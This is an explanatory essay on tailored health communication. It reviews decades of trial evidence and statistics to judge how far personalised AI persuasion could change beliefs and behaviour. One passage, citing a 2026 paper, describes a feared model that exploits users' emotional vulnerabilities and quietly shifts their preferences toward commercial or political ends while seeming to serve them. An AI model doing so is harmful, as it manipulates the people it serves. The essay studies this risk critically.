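# Tailored health messages and the limits of personalised AI persuasion

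## What message tailoring is, and the argument drawn from it

Message tailoring is the practice of fitting a message to one person, using information gathered about them. Health researchers developed it through the 1990s, once computers had made it practical to print a different leaflet for every reader, and have since tried it on smoking, diet, exercise and cancer screening. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter, Resnicow et al., 2008) reviewed more than a decade of this work and called the results "generally positive but not consistently so".

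Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also tailor their messages to a person during a conversation. Some researchers fear what this could do to people's beliefs and choices. Others reply that tailoring has never achieved very much. Whether the health trials support that reply depends a good deal on what they tested and measured.

### From questionnaire to letter

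Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman (1999), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, describe the method in five steps: analyse the problem, write a questionnaire, write the messages, build a database for the answers, and write rules that link answers to messages. Their running example is a smoker, Jane Doe, who might quit but fears gaining weight.

Before Jane sees a question, the designers work out what keeps people smoking: how ready they are to quit, how addicted they are to nicotine, how confident they feel of succeeding. They turn this list into a questionnaire with fixed answers, because they write every passage in advance and can only write for answers they foresee. Suppose 100 smokers give 15 different reasons for wanting to quit, and 90 of them name one of the same five. The designers must then choose between a short list that misses ten people and a long one that tires everybody. Kreuter and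 colleagues knew of no data to guide that choice.

The designers then build the message library, a file of every passage that any reader might receive. For each possible answer, they choose a suitable strategy and draft a rough message. They test these drafts on people like the intended readers and expand the successful ones into full passages, each with a label. The passage for Jane's worry is labelled BARRIER.WEIGHT.GAIN. Her answers go into a database, where a 3 in the field QUIT.SMOKING.BARRIER means concern about weight gain. If the field holds a 3, a rule inserts the weight-gain passage into that person's quitting plan. In 1999, the merge command in Microsoft Word was enough to run this rule.

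Worry about weight is common among smokers who plan to quit, as *Factors Associated with Higher Body Mass Index, Weight Concern, and Weight Gain* (2009) found among 2,009 smokers in four countries. The worry has a basis, since *The Utilization of National Tobacco Cessation Services among Female Smokers* (2021) cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which people who had stopped smoking for twelve months weighed 4 to 5 kg more on average. Jane's letter could start with that figure and go on to ways of limiting the gain, in a paragraph that smokers who ticked a different box would not receive.

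A small set of written passages can produce many different letters. Kreuter and colleagues imagine an exercise programme with 8 messages about barriers, 6 about goals, 10 about types of exercise, 7 about risk and 6 about benefits. Picking one from each set gives 8 × 6 × 10 × 7 × 6 = 20,160 combinations from only 37 passages. To test whether people differ enough to need this variety, they applied a tailoring programme's rules to data from 885 patients in Missouri. Of the 190 smokers among them, 186 would have received a different combination of quitting messages. Kreuter and colleagues took this as a sign that people need more individual treatment. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two letters that differ in a single paragraph count as different combinations, and that paragraph may not matter to either reader.

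Later programmes replaced the letter with a web page. Enwald and Huotari (2010), in *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication*, describe three generations of tailoring: print, interactive media such as websites, and mobile devices. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Multiple Tailored Smoking Cessation Program* (2012) describes a Dutch web programme that showed smokers feedback on the screen directly after they answered its questions. The programme matched the feedback to each smoker's gender, attitudes, social surroundings, confidence, intention to quit, plans for coping and smoking habits. This was faster than sending a letter, but the programme still worked by collecting answers and returning matching text.

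Tailoring is expected to work mostly by increasing attention. It removes what does not concern the reader, so the rest feels more relevant, and people think harder about what feels relevant to them. Kreuter and colleagues took this link between relevance and thought from the elaboration likelihood model, a 1980s theory of persuasion on which careful thought about a message makes lasting change more likely. Tailoring also carries the risk of what they call a "tailoring misfire", in which the rules send someone the wrong passage. Their example is advice to exercise vigorously that reaches a person with a serious heart condition.

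### Tailoring, targeting and using someone's name

Targeting fits a message to a group whose members share some characteristic, such as a quit-smoking manual for African-Americans or a leaflet on breast screening for older women. The writer knows something about the group but has not questioned individual readers, and so has to assume that they are alike in the ways that matter. Tailoring does not rely on this assumption. According to Kreuter and colleagues, a tailored message must be intended for one specific person, draw on characteristics of that person that are relevant to the outcome, and be based on an individual assessment.

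Inserting a name does not meet that standard. Kreuter and colleagues cite junk mail that greets its recipient by name and announces a possible prize of $2,500,000. The sender knows only the reader's name, which has no bearing on whether or why the reader would act.

Definitions of tailoring differ. Hawkins and colleagues include the use of a name, which they class as personalisation, a strategy that covers anything that signals "this is for you". Their other two strategies are feedback, which means telling people what is known about them, and content matching, which means choosing the substance of the message to suit them. The CDC, the US public health agency, summarises their article in *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health* (2010), which includes a sample paragraph that combines all three. It tells a parent that, by their own answers, they exercise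 less than the Surgeon General recommends, and it mentions their two young children. It also offers ways round their lack of time and fear of injury, the only one of the three elements that changes what the message advises.

*Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* (2020), a paper on sun protection for people with a rare skin disease, points out that writers often use "tailoring" and "personalisation" interchangeably. The more useful convention is to reserve "tailoring" for Kreuter and colleagues' narrow sense and to use "personalisation" for any use of data about a person to shape what that person sees or hears. Writing on AI mostly uses "personalisation", which can cover anything from a chatbot that knows a user's age to one that remembers months of conversation.

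### How researchers measure the gain

The gain from tailoring is how much more a tailored message persuades than a generic one, which treats the same subject in the same words for everyone. The total persuasive effect of a tailored message is the difference it makes compared with sending no message. For example, if 4 smokers in 100 quit with no letter, 7 with a good generic letter and 8 with a tailored one, the gain from tailoring is 1 in 100 and the total effect of the tailored letter is 4 in 100.

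Published figures sometimes mix the gain from tailoring with the total effect of the tailored advice. *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* (Hodgins, Gnich and colleagues, 2016) cites a pooled analysis of six trials of tailored advice given face to face. Depending on the trial, the comparison group had received usual care, generic material or tailored print, so the pooled result does not isolate either effect.

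The simplest unit for measuring an effect is the percentage point, which is one person in a hundred for a behaviour and one point on a scale from 0 to 100 for an attitude or intention. Health studies also report risk ratios, which divide one group's rate by the other's and can sound larger than the change they describe. Hodgins and colleagues quote a ratio of 1.28 from a review of tailored smoking materials. If 5 in 100 people would have quit anyway, that ratio means 6.4 in 100 quit with the materials, an increase of 1.4 percentage points.

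To compare studies that used different scales, researchers convert their results to an effect size. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. The measure r is a correlation, in this case between which message people received and how they scored afterwards. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. When the two groups are the same size, one converts into the other:

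d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of 0.1 gives a d of 0.2 / √0.99, or about 0.201, so for small effects d is roughly twice r. Both values are conventionally considered small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who received the tailored message score above the generic group's average, compared with 50% if tailoring added nothing. The difference in points depends on how spread out the scores are. On a 100-point attitude scale, a d of 0.2 is 5 points if the standard deviation is 25, and 2 points if it is 10.

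Any such estimate comes with uncertainty, and two kinds of interval describe it. A confidence interval is the range in which the average effect plausibly lies. For the six face-to-face trials the pooled d was 0.487, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.96, so the average could be next to nothing or very large. A prediction interval is the range in which the effect in the next similar study plausibly lies. It is usually much wider, because it has to allow for real differences between studies as well as for error in the average:

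confidence interval ≈ average ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval ≈ average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error, the uncertainty in the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. (With few studies, the multiplier needs to be somewhat above 1.96.) In an invented case, the average d is 0.15, the SE is 0.02 and τ is 0.15. The confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.19, so the average benefit is small but precisely estimated. The prediction interval is much wider, from about −0.15 to 0.45, so the next programme might do three times as well as the average or worse than the generic leaflet. More trials would shrink the SE but not τ.

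### The fear and the reply

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what individual users want, but concedes that a model with a grasp of someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities "could craft maximally persuasive content". Advertising and propaganda have to appeal broadly, whereas such a model would be able to identify which arguments convince a particular person and which framings are most likely to overcome their resistance. The paper also warns that a system could slowly shift what its users want in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them.

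Simon and Altay give the best-developed reply in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay on AI and elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat the fear as an extension of microtargeting, the online delivery of political messages chosen using data about the recipient, which became notorious through the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. They grant that a campaign can now generate a separate message for every voter, but argue that the messages won't necessarily work. Politically targeted advertising has had "at best small and context-dependent effects", and they find little evidence that personalised output from AI persuades better than a generic message. Simon restates the case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), where he accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments. He still holds that personalising to people's attitudes and demographics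 adds little, but his main argument is now that it is hard to get people's attention at all.

Simon and Altay rest their case on political advertising. Where they mention health, it is to say that campaigns urging people to eat better or stop smoking achieve little next to higher cigarette prices or cheaper healthy food, which is a point about campaigns in general and not about tailoring. But the tailoring trials offer the same kind of reply a longer record to stand on, and one that comes closer to the matter, since these programmes did ask each person questions and did write to the answers. With that record as its evidence, the argument has four premises:

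1. Tailoring adds little to a good generic message.
2. What a model does when it personalises is the same kind of thing as tailoring.
3. If tailoring adds little, personalised AI persuades little.
4. If the average effect is small, so is the harm.

The conclusion is that personalised AI persuasion can do little harm. This conclusion depends on all four premises, because each one after the first extends the result to something new.

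The trials test the claim that tailoring adds little to a good leaflet. The leaflet has to be good because almost anything can beat a poor one. Extending the result to AI assumes that a model in conversation does essentially what the rules did for Jane Doe, although the model has no fixed library and can ask a follow-up question. Experiments with language models test this assumption more directly, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites findings on both sides. The argument then moves from "adds little" to "persuades little", replacing a claim about the gain from tailoring with one about the total persuasive effect. Finally, it moves from an average over many people to the damage done, which also depends on how many people a system reaches, who they are and what it persuades them to do.

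### Three meanings of "bound"

The claim that the tailoring record puts a bound on AI persuasion could refer to any of three quantities. The first is the average gain with the particular letters, questionnaire and readers tested. The second is the most that perfect tailoring could add, if the sender always knew which available message would move each person furthest. The third is the most that any form of persuasion could achieve, compared with no attempt to persuade.

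Suppose a health service has two letters for smokers, one about health and one about money. Half of its smokers respond better to the first and half to the second. The better letter raises a smoker's intention to quit by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the other raises it by 2. Sending everyone either letter produces an average rise of 4 points. Perfect matching would produce 6, so tailoring could add at most 2 points. If the questionnaire used for matching sorts only three smokers in four correctly, the average rise is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 points. In a trial, the tailored letters would then outperform a generic one by 1 point.

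In symbols, write y(i, m) for the change that message m produces in person i, compared with no message. The most that perfect tailoring could add is

average over i of [max over m of y(i, m)] − max over m of [average over i of y(i, m)]

In the first term, each person gets the message that works best for them, and in the second, everyone gets the single message that works best on average. The gap between the terms is zero if one message is best for everybody, and it grows as people differ more in what persuades them. It also depends on which messages are available, so a ceiling calculated for two letters applies only to those two.

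The most that any persuasion could achieve has no second term, because it is measured against sending no message. It is also the maximum over everything a persuader might say or do, including an hour's conversation or a third letter that nobody at the health service has thought of.

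## How much tailoring adds to a health message

Of these three quantities, the health trials measure only the average gain. The best-known estimate comes from *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007), which pooled 57 studies of printed materials with 58,454 participants in total. It gave larger studies more weight and found a correlation of r = 0.074 between receiving a tailored message and changing one's behaviour. The result varied with what tailoring was compared with, the behaviour, the number of contacts and the length of the follow-up.

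### What a correlation of 0.074 means for people

An r of 0.074 corresponds to a d of about 0.15. To apply this to something people either do or don't do, analysts often turn d into an odds ratio. The odds of an action are the number of people who take it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

ln(odds ratio) = d × π / √3 ≈ 0.27, so the odds ratio ≈ 1.31

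Suppose 10 people in 100 change their behaviour without tailoring. Their odds are 10/90, or 0.111. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.31 gives odds of 0.145, which means 12.7 people in 100 change. Tailoring then adds 2.7 percentage points, or one more person for every 37 who receive the tailored version. The gain depends on the starting rate. The same odds ratio raises 2 in 100 to 2.6, and 50 in 100 to nearly 57.

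This conversion assumes that each yes or no reflects a smooth underlying tendency. Analysts can also read r directly, as the correlation between which message someone got and whether they changed, both treated as yes-or-no facts. On that reading, 10 in 100 becomes nearly 15 in 100.

The choice between the direct reading and the odds-ratio method also matters for the other large synthesis of this period, *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010). It pooled 88 programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and mammography, with 106,243 participants by the count in *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* reports that the review's 32 smoking studies had an average effect size of 0.16, and that 20% of people in the tailored groups had quit at the last follow-up,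 against 14% in the comparison groups. That six-point gap fits the direct reading, whereas the odds-ratio method would have turned 14% into only about 18%. At the rates common in these trials, an effect size of about 0.15 can therefore mean three to six extra people in a hundred.

Even the six points do not measure the effect of tailoring alone, because some comparison groups in the smoking studies only answered questions, while others received untailored help. The iQuit protocol also notes that Krebs and colleagues did not state whether all 32 studies were randomised.

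Web programmes have done about as well as print. In 2013 Lustria and colleagues pooled 40 studies of tailored web programmes with 20,180 participants and found that the programmes outperformed the comparison conditions by a d of 0.139 when they ended. In the 21 studies with a later follow-up, d was 0.158.

The figures for mammography are somewhat higher. Sohl and Moyer (2007), in *Tailored interventions to promote mammography screening*, pooled 28 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.42, which would raise a screening rate of 50% to about 59%. Krebs and colleagues found rates of 56% with tailoring and 50% without it. In Sohl and Moyer's data, it made little difference whether the message was delivered in person, by telephone or in print. The strongest programmes followed the Health Belief Model, which holds that people act when a threat seems serious and the benefits of acting seem to outweigh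 the obstacles, and also included a doctor's recommendation. This makes the effect of tailoring harder to isolate, since a doctor's recommendation could well increase screening without any tailoring.

### What the tailored message has to beat

All these averages mix comparisons to some degree. Three reviews separate them, and so come closer to addressing the first premise, about a good generic message. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covered printed help for smokers in *Do printed self-help materials help people to quit smoking?* (2019). Latimer, Brawley and Bassett (2010), in *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, found 12 trials of tailored advice for healthy adults. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, looked at people who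 had long-term conditions or were at risk of them. Their review reports Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples.

| Review | Outcome | Tailored against no relevant message | Tailored against a generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Not smoking after at least six months | Risk ratio 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51); 10 studies, 14,359 people | Risk ratio 1.07 (0.89 to 1.30) with equal contact; 10 studies, 11,024 people |
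| Latimer and colleagues | Physical activity | Significantly better in 6 of 6 trials | Significantly better in 1 of 6 trials |
| Hao and colleagues | Physical activity | g = 0.29 (0.12 to 0.46); 10 trials, 3,136 people | g = 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25); 9 trials, 3,992 people |

In each review the gain from tailoring, in the last column, is much smaller or less certain than the total persuasive effect beside it.

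If 6 smokers in 100 would quit with no materials, a risk ratio of 1.34 means that about 8 would quit with tailored ones. Cochrane also pooled 11 studies comparing untailored self-help materials with no materials and found a ratio of 1.19, which means about 7.1 would quit. On these figures, more than half of the tailored booklet's benefit comes from sending any booklet at all. The calculation is rough because the two ratios come from separate sets of trials.

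In the direct comparison with equal contact, the estimated gain was even smaller, from 7.1 quitters in 100 to 7.6, and Cochrane concluded that there was no evidence of benefit. But the confidence interval around 7.6 is wide, from 6.3 to 9.2. The odds ratio of 1.31 derived from Noar and colleagues' result would give 9.1 quitters in 100, which is within that interval, so the Cochrane result doesn't rule out a gain of that size, though it offers little support for one.

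The amount of contact matters a good deal. In nine further studies with 14,166 people, the tailored group received more mailings than the untailored group, and the ratio was 1.42, with a confidence interval from 1.20 to 1.68. The extra mailings may have produced that advantage regardless of their content. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review, which the iQuit protocol quotes, combined 25 trials with different comparisons into a single ratio of 1.31, so a reader could easily have credited tailoring with the effect of extra mailings.

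Tailored programmes often include more than one mailing because participants report how they are getting on and receive replies based on their answers. A trial that holds the number of mailings equal may therefore leave out part of what tailoring does in practice. But a health service can also send a generic letter three times, at less cost, so a fair test has to allow as many generic mailings as tailored ones.

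A Japanese trial shows how much a weak comparison can exaggerate the result. Ishikawa, Hirai and colleagues (2012), in *Cost-effectiveness of a tailored intervention designed to increase breast cancer screening*, recruited 1,859 women in their fifties who had no recorded mammogram in the past two years. A short survey asked whether they intended to have one and how much they worried about breast cancer. Women who intended to have a mammogram received clear instructions on where, when and how to get one. Among those who did not, the worried women read that early detection improves the chance of a cure, and the others read that late detection raises the risk of death. The comparison group received a reminder that they were due for screening, with general information about the procedure.

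Over the next five months, 19.9% of the tailored group had a mammogram, against 5.8% of the comparison group. Clinics recorded the attendances, so faulty memory or a wish to please could not have inflated the gap. This was a striking success for a local government, and each screening cost less than with the plain reminder (30 US dollars against 52). It was a poor test of tailoring, though, because only the tailored letters contained facts about the disease and the value of early detection. Ishikawa and colleagues say that the difference cannot be put down to "tailoring per se". The trial did not test sending everyone the same good letter, with the instructions and all the facts, which might have done nearly as well.

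### One trial up close

In Latimer and colleagues' count, tailored messages about exercise did significantly better than generic ones in only one of six trials. Those trials do not quite justify concluding that tailoring almost never helps. *Effects of tailored, personalized and general health messages on physical activity* (Bull, Kreuter and Scharff, 1999) reports one of the other five, and its details are useful because it distinguished tailored messages from ones that only looked personal.

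The researchers randomly assigned 272 primary care patients to receive tailored advice, a general message with personal touches, the same sort of general message without them, or only their usual medical care. *Quality assessment of message tailoring studies*, a trial-by-trial table that accompanies Latimer and colleagues' review, gives more details of the design. All the patients were thinking about becoming more active or preparing to. The tailored text reflected their readiness, goal, reasons for exercising, obstacles and preferred activities. The researchers mailed it once, three days after the first assessment, and asked about activity again after three months.

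For everyday activity, as distinct from exercise in leisure time, the results were as follows:

| Group | More active after three months | Less active after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 65% | 18% |
| General with personal touches | 46% | 38% |
| General | 56% | 38% |
| Usual care | 54% | 38% |

Tailoring seems to have kept people from slipping back, where the groups differed most. The p-value for the overall pattern was 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and leisure-time activity did not differ significantly between the groups. Latimer and colleagues' table lists the trial as "No difference in PA" (physical activity).

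The trial was too small to settle much, which is not clear from that entry. If its four groups were equal, each had 68 people, and the 9-point gap between tailored and general advice would have a confidence interval from about −7 to 25 points. That range includes both slight harm from tailoring and a very large benefit. The personalised group did worse than patients who received no message, 46% against 54%. The personal touches may have put people off, but with groups this small, chance is the more likely explanation.

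A trial needs roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.15. Latimer and colleagues looked at six trials that compared tailored messages with generic ones, and five of these had fewer than 300 people in total. Most trials of that size will miss a gain as small as the one Noar and colleagues found, even if it is real. The sixth trial, with 1,559 employees at 11 workplaces, found no overall difference, but among employees who were not already exercising regularly, the tailored group reported more activity. Results favoured tailoring in three of the five non-significant trials, either overall or in a subgroup like this one.

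Latimer and colleagues suggest another reason for the poor score. Many of the generic messages happened to suit people who were already active, and these people made up around 40% of the participants in most of the trials.

So the score shows that the gain is too small for small trials to detect reliably, not that it is zero. Small size mattered less when the comparison group received nothing on exercise. One of those six trials had 65 participants and still found a clear effect. This would be expected if the total effect of a tailored message is much larger than the gain from tailoring it.

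### How long the effect lasts

The effects of tailored programmes on health behaviour, compared with no treatment, tend to fade. *Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Tailored Interventions over Time* (2008), a conference paper, pooled 81 studies with 57,456 participants. In the first 12 weeks, tailored print had an effect size (d) of 0.41, while programmes delivered in person, by telephone or by computer had effects between 0.24 and 0.32. After 48 to 96 weeks, effects across all channels ranged from 0.09 to 0.18. About 66% of people who received tailored print did better than the untreated average at first, but by the end of the period only 54% to 57% of people who received any tailored programme did.

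By contrast, the gap between tailored and untailored programmes held steady over time for print, telephone and face-to-face programmes. If that is right, the effect of receiving any help accounts for most of the fading, and the gain from tailoring, though small from the start, makes up a growing share of the remaining effect. In Lustria and colleagues' web studies, the later result was likewise no lower than the first. The evidence is indirect in both cases, because the long and short follow-ups came from different sets of studies.

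Krebs and colleagues also found that effects shrank after a programme ended. They shrank more slowly for programmes that reassessed people and tailored the advice again than for those that relied on a single questionnaire. In an earlier dissertation, *Computerized, tailored, theory-based interventions for health behavior change*, Krebs found the steepest drops more than six months after a programme ended, although the overall downward trend was not statistically significant. Programmes with calls from a counsellor had larger effects at first in the dissertation than those that tailored their advice again, but the advantage did not last.

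Two of the exercise trials illustrate the pattern. In one, 462 Australian adults received either a single mailing of tailored booklets or nothing. The tailored group was more active after two months, but the difference had disappeared by six months. In the other, 194 inactive adults received either tailored or standard advice, and the researchers sent new tailored material after one month and after three. The groups did not differ at one month, but the tailored group was more likely to meet the recommended level of activity at three months and was still ahead at six. This was the only one of the six trials to show a significant advantage over a generic message.

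Sohl and Moyer's mammography results fit as well. Tailoring had a larger effect when the studies counted a single recent mammogram than when they counted regular ones. A letter can prompt someone to make one appointment, but regular screening requires them to keep making appointments long after they receive it.

### Programmes that keep adjusting

If repeated tailoring has longer-lasting effects, continuous tailoring should work better still. With phones and activity trackers, programmes can adjust advice weekly, daily or even by the minute, which is called dynamic tailoring. *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions targeting physical activity* (Hietbrink, Lansink and colleagues, 2025) found 61 such programmes for people with chronic diseases. A typical programme counted steps and sent messages about them. Over a quarter also used circumstances such as location or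 the weather, and some used mood or stress.

Only 26 of the 61 programmes had been tested against a control group, and Hietbrink and colleagues conclude that their added value over usual care or existing programmes remains uncertain. Of the 24 studies that measured physical activity, 9 found a significant advantage over the control group, 6 did not, and 9 reported no test of the difference. For diet, 2 of 11 studies found an advantage. Even the studies that found an advantage do not isolate the effect of tailoring, because a control group on usual care lacks the app, the tracker and the reminders as well as the tailoring.

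Part of the trouble is that people stop using these programmes, and even well-tailored advice cannot persuade people who don't open it. In one programme, participation fell from 90.8% at the start to 19.9% in the final session. The programmes were also less sophisticated than the word "dynamic" suggests. About three quarters followed rules that experts had written in advance, much as Jane Doe's letter did, and only eight used data-driven methods such as machine learning. Several of the more advanced programmes had no published results yet.

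In *Effect of Tailoring in an Internet-Based Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Wangberg, Nilsen and colleagues (2011) complained that few researchers had tried to separate the tailoring in an online programme from everything else in it. Newer work has not filled this gap. *Tailoring in eHealth lifestyle interventions targeting people with cardiometabolic conditions*, a review published in September 2026, covers 27 programmes for people with heart or metabolic disease and lower socioeconomic position. Only four evaluations compared a tailored programme, or parts of one, with an untailored version. Most of the evaluations that looked at the tailoring asked participants or experts for their opinion of it.

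Some published figures look more favourable. *Efficacy of a Mobile Phone–Based Life-Skills Training Program for Addiction Prevention*, a trial report from July 2026, cites a pooled analysis of health programmes delivered by text message. Programmes that tailored their messages had an average d of 0.27, those that only targeted a group had 0.07, and those that did both had 0.44. The difference between 0.27 and 0.07 may not all come from tailoring, because nobody randomly assigned the programmes to tailor or to target. The teams that tailored may also have written better messages, sent more of them or chosen easier behaviours to change.

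### Self-reports and missing results

Most of these figures rest on what people told researchers about themselves. In all 12 of Latimer and colleagues' trials, participants reported their own activity. People who have just received advice about exercise may overstate how much they do, and those whose advice refers to their own answers may feel more obliged to report progress. Overstatement distorts the estimated gain from tailoring only if one group overstates more than the other.

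Hao and colleagues provide the most direct check on whether self-reports exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. When they compared tailored messages with general information, g was 0.20 where people reported their own activity and 0.12 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.27) where a device such as a pedometer measured it. Exaggeration would produce this pattern, but with nine trials a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.40). When tailored messages were compared with no message, the two kinds of measurement gave almost the same result. Self-report may account for some of the apparent gain, but there are too few data to estimate how much.

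The changes in step counts recorded by the devices also varied widely between trials. In a Belgian trial with 139 heart patients, the tailored group added about 2,100 steps and the comparison group about 1,100. In a four-year English trial, with 690 people at risk of diabetes in this comparison, steps fell in both groups, by 296 with tailoring and 385 without. A rough prediction interval from Hao and colleagues' nine trials runs from −0.1 to 0.4, so the next programme could plausibly have no effect or more than twice the average effect.

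The effects of tailoring on diet are harder to check. Enwald and Huotari cite a review in which 20 of 26 studies of tailored nutrition advice found significant effects, compared with 3 of 11 on physical activity. Nearly two decades later, every programme in Hietbrink and colleagues' review that tailored its advice to people's diets still relied on their own reports of what they ate. No one knows how much of the apparent benefit objective measures would confirm.

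Smoking and screening allow firmer tests. The Cochrane review used the strictest definition of quitting that each study offered, with biochemical confirmation where it existed, and found the smallest gain over generic materials of any of the reviews. But the smoking studies that Krebs and colleagues pooled showed a larger effect for prolonged abstinence (0.24, in 16 studies) than for abstinence at a single moment. If tailoring only made people more eager to claim that they had quit, asking about prolonged abstinence should have shrunk the effect.

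The published trials may also be unrepresentative of all the trials researchers ran. Suppose the true d is 0.15 and every trial has 100 people in each group. A result then has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If journals printed only significant results, the published average would be at least 0.28, almost twice the true effect. The actual averages are close to 0.15, so selection on that scale seems unlikely, but milder selection would be hard to detect. Lustria and colleagues found no evidence of selection. Hao and colleagues ran several tests, and one suggested that effects were suspiciously large in small trials (p = 0.02 for the comparison with general information). The others did not, but with about ten trials in each comparison, none of the tests had much power.

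Selective reporting within a paper is easier to see. *Effectiveness of a tailored communication intervention to improve physical activity*, a twelve-month trial with hypertensive patients published in 2024, found that activity improved within the tailored group but did not differ significantly between groups. The paper nevertheless concludes that tailored communication produced the improvement. People who join a trial about exercise often become more active whatever they receive, as 54% of Bull and colleagues' patients did with no message. The nine activity studies in Hietbrink and colleagues' review that reported no comparison between groups leave the same doubt about the effect of tailoring, because researchers usually report favourable comparisons.

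Both distortions are more likely to have raised the published gain than lowered it, so a d of 0.15 is probably a generous estimate of the average gain over a good generic message that people receive as often as the tailored one. The first premise holds on average for the programmes that researchers have tested.

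## Why the gain is small, and what sets its ceiling

Such a small average gain has two possible explanations. People may respond to health messages so similarly that tailoring can add little, or they may respond very differently and the questionnaires have measured those differences poorly. An AI system that knows far more about its users might make up for poor questionnaires, but it would still gain little from tailoring if people respond alike.

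### How a tailored message can fail

Tailoring is meant to make people read more closely, which helps only when the arguments are strong. Thinking hard about a good case for quitting gives a smoker more reasons to agree with it, but thinking hard about a weak case makes its flaws easier to notice. Tailoring also adds little for people who would have read carefully anyway, who may include many of those who sign up for a quit-smoking trial.

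*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* examined this mechanism in experiments on political attitudes. Some participants received messages that an AI had customised to them, and others talked with an AI meant to make them think harder about the issue. Almost every version changed attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither customisation nor conversation did demonstrably better than a single generic message.

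Even someone who reads closely may get a message tailored to the wrong trait. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, point out that health programmes mostly tailor to people's beliefs and past behaviour, and assume that everyone has the same motives. Someone who doubts that sunscreen matters for their health is therefore given more health information. If that person cares mainly about how their skin looks, the information corrects their belief but doesn't change their behaviour.

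Researchers may also choose the right trait but measure it badly. They often infer people's values from their nationality, for example by treating Americans as individualists. Many Americans hold more collectivist values than individualist ones, so an appeal to independence won't match their values. A questionnaire avoids this mistake, but it records what people generally want, which may not be what they want when the message arrives.

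Finally, people may be too alike for the trait to matter. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, asked 689 American adults how important six reasons for volunteering were to them. Of these adults, 89% rated acting on their values above their own average for the six reasons, and 85% rated learning something above it. An appeal to values would suit nearly everyone, so a charity would gain little by questioning each person to find the exceptions.

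### Matching messages to motives

If health programmes have been using the wrong traits, matching messages to people's motives should work better. The 2022 review by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experiments that did this, with 206,482 participants. In a typical case, people who want to build relationships see an appeal for volunteers that stresses networking, while people with altruistic goals see one that stresses the benefits to society. The average effect was r = 0.20 (a d of about 0.40), more than twice the r of 0.074 that Noar and colleagues found for printed health materials.

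The average varied with the message on the other side of the comparison and with how the researchers knew people's motives:

| What varied | Condition | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison message | Conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 |
| Comparison message | Unrelated to the person's motives | 0.19 |
| Comparison message | Generic | 0.17 |
| Comparison message | Matched to fewer characteristics | 0.16 |
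| Source of the motive | Induced by the researchers | 0.22 |
| Source of the motive | Measured | 0.17 |
| Source of the motive | Inferred from group membership | 0.14 |

In the experiments with induced motives, researchers didn't have to learn anything about the participants. They gave people a task that brought a certain goal to mind, or chose a product with an obvious purpose, such as an air conditioner or a greeting card, and matched the message to that. This is the closest researchers come to knowing the motive for certain, although such tasks don't always work. Yet the average effect was only 0.22, compared with 0.17 when researchers relied on questionnaires. The difference between measured and inferred motives was not statistically significant. All these comparisons are between different experiments, which also differed in their topics and participants, but they give little sign that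 better measurement alone would produce a much larger effect.

The overall figure of 0.20 also comes from easier conditions than the health trials had. University students made up the samples in 64% of the experiments. Of the 2,219 results on attitudes, 2,194 were measured on the day people saw the message, and none were measured more than six months later. Among patients and people at risk of a disease, the average was below 0.10. For self-reported behaviour, it was 0.077 in the main set of 56 studies, almost the same as Noar and colleagues' figure. Smoking trials weigh heavily in that group, and smoking is hard to change with any message.

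The average effect on observed behaviour was larger, at 0.18 across 62 studies. This is evidence that matching changes what people do as well as what they say. But 97% of the results after a single message in this literature were measured the same day, so it provides little evidence about whether people keep up a new habit.

Matching to motives is also unreliable. The prediction interval for all outcomes combined ran from −0.375 to 0.662, and most intervals for particular outcomes ran from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect about one effect in ten to be −0.20 or lower, which would mean the matched message did clearly worse. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they report, about a quarter are below zero.

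### The cost of a mismatch

Matched messages look most effective when compared with messages that conflict with people's motives. This could be because the fit makes the matched message more persuasive, or because the conflicting message puts people off. If the conflicting message accounts for most of the difference, a generic message that puts nobody off would bring much of the benefit without tailoring.

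The 2025 paper by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues reports two experiments designed to separate these effects. In the first, the 689 adults who had rated their reasons for volunteering each read one of seven descriptions of an invented environmental organisation. Some descriptions clashed with a particular motive. For instance, telling people to put aside selfish desires would clash with wanting to get something out of volunteering. People were less willing to volunteer when the description conflicted with their motives, especially when those motives were important to them.

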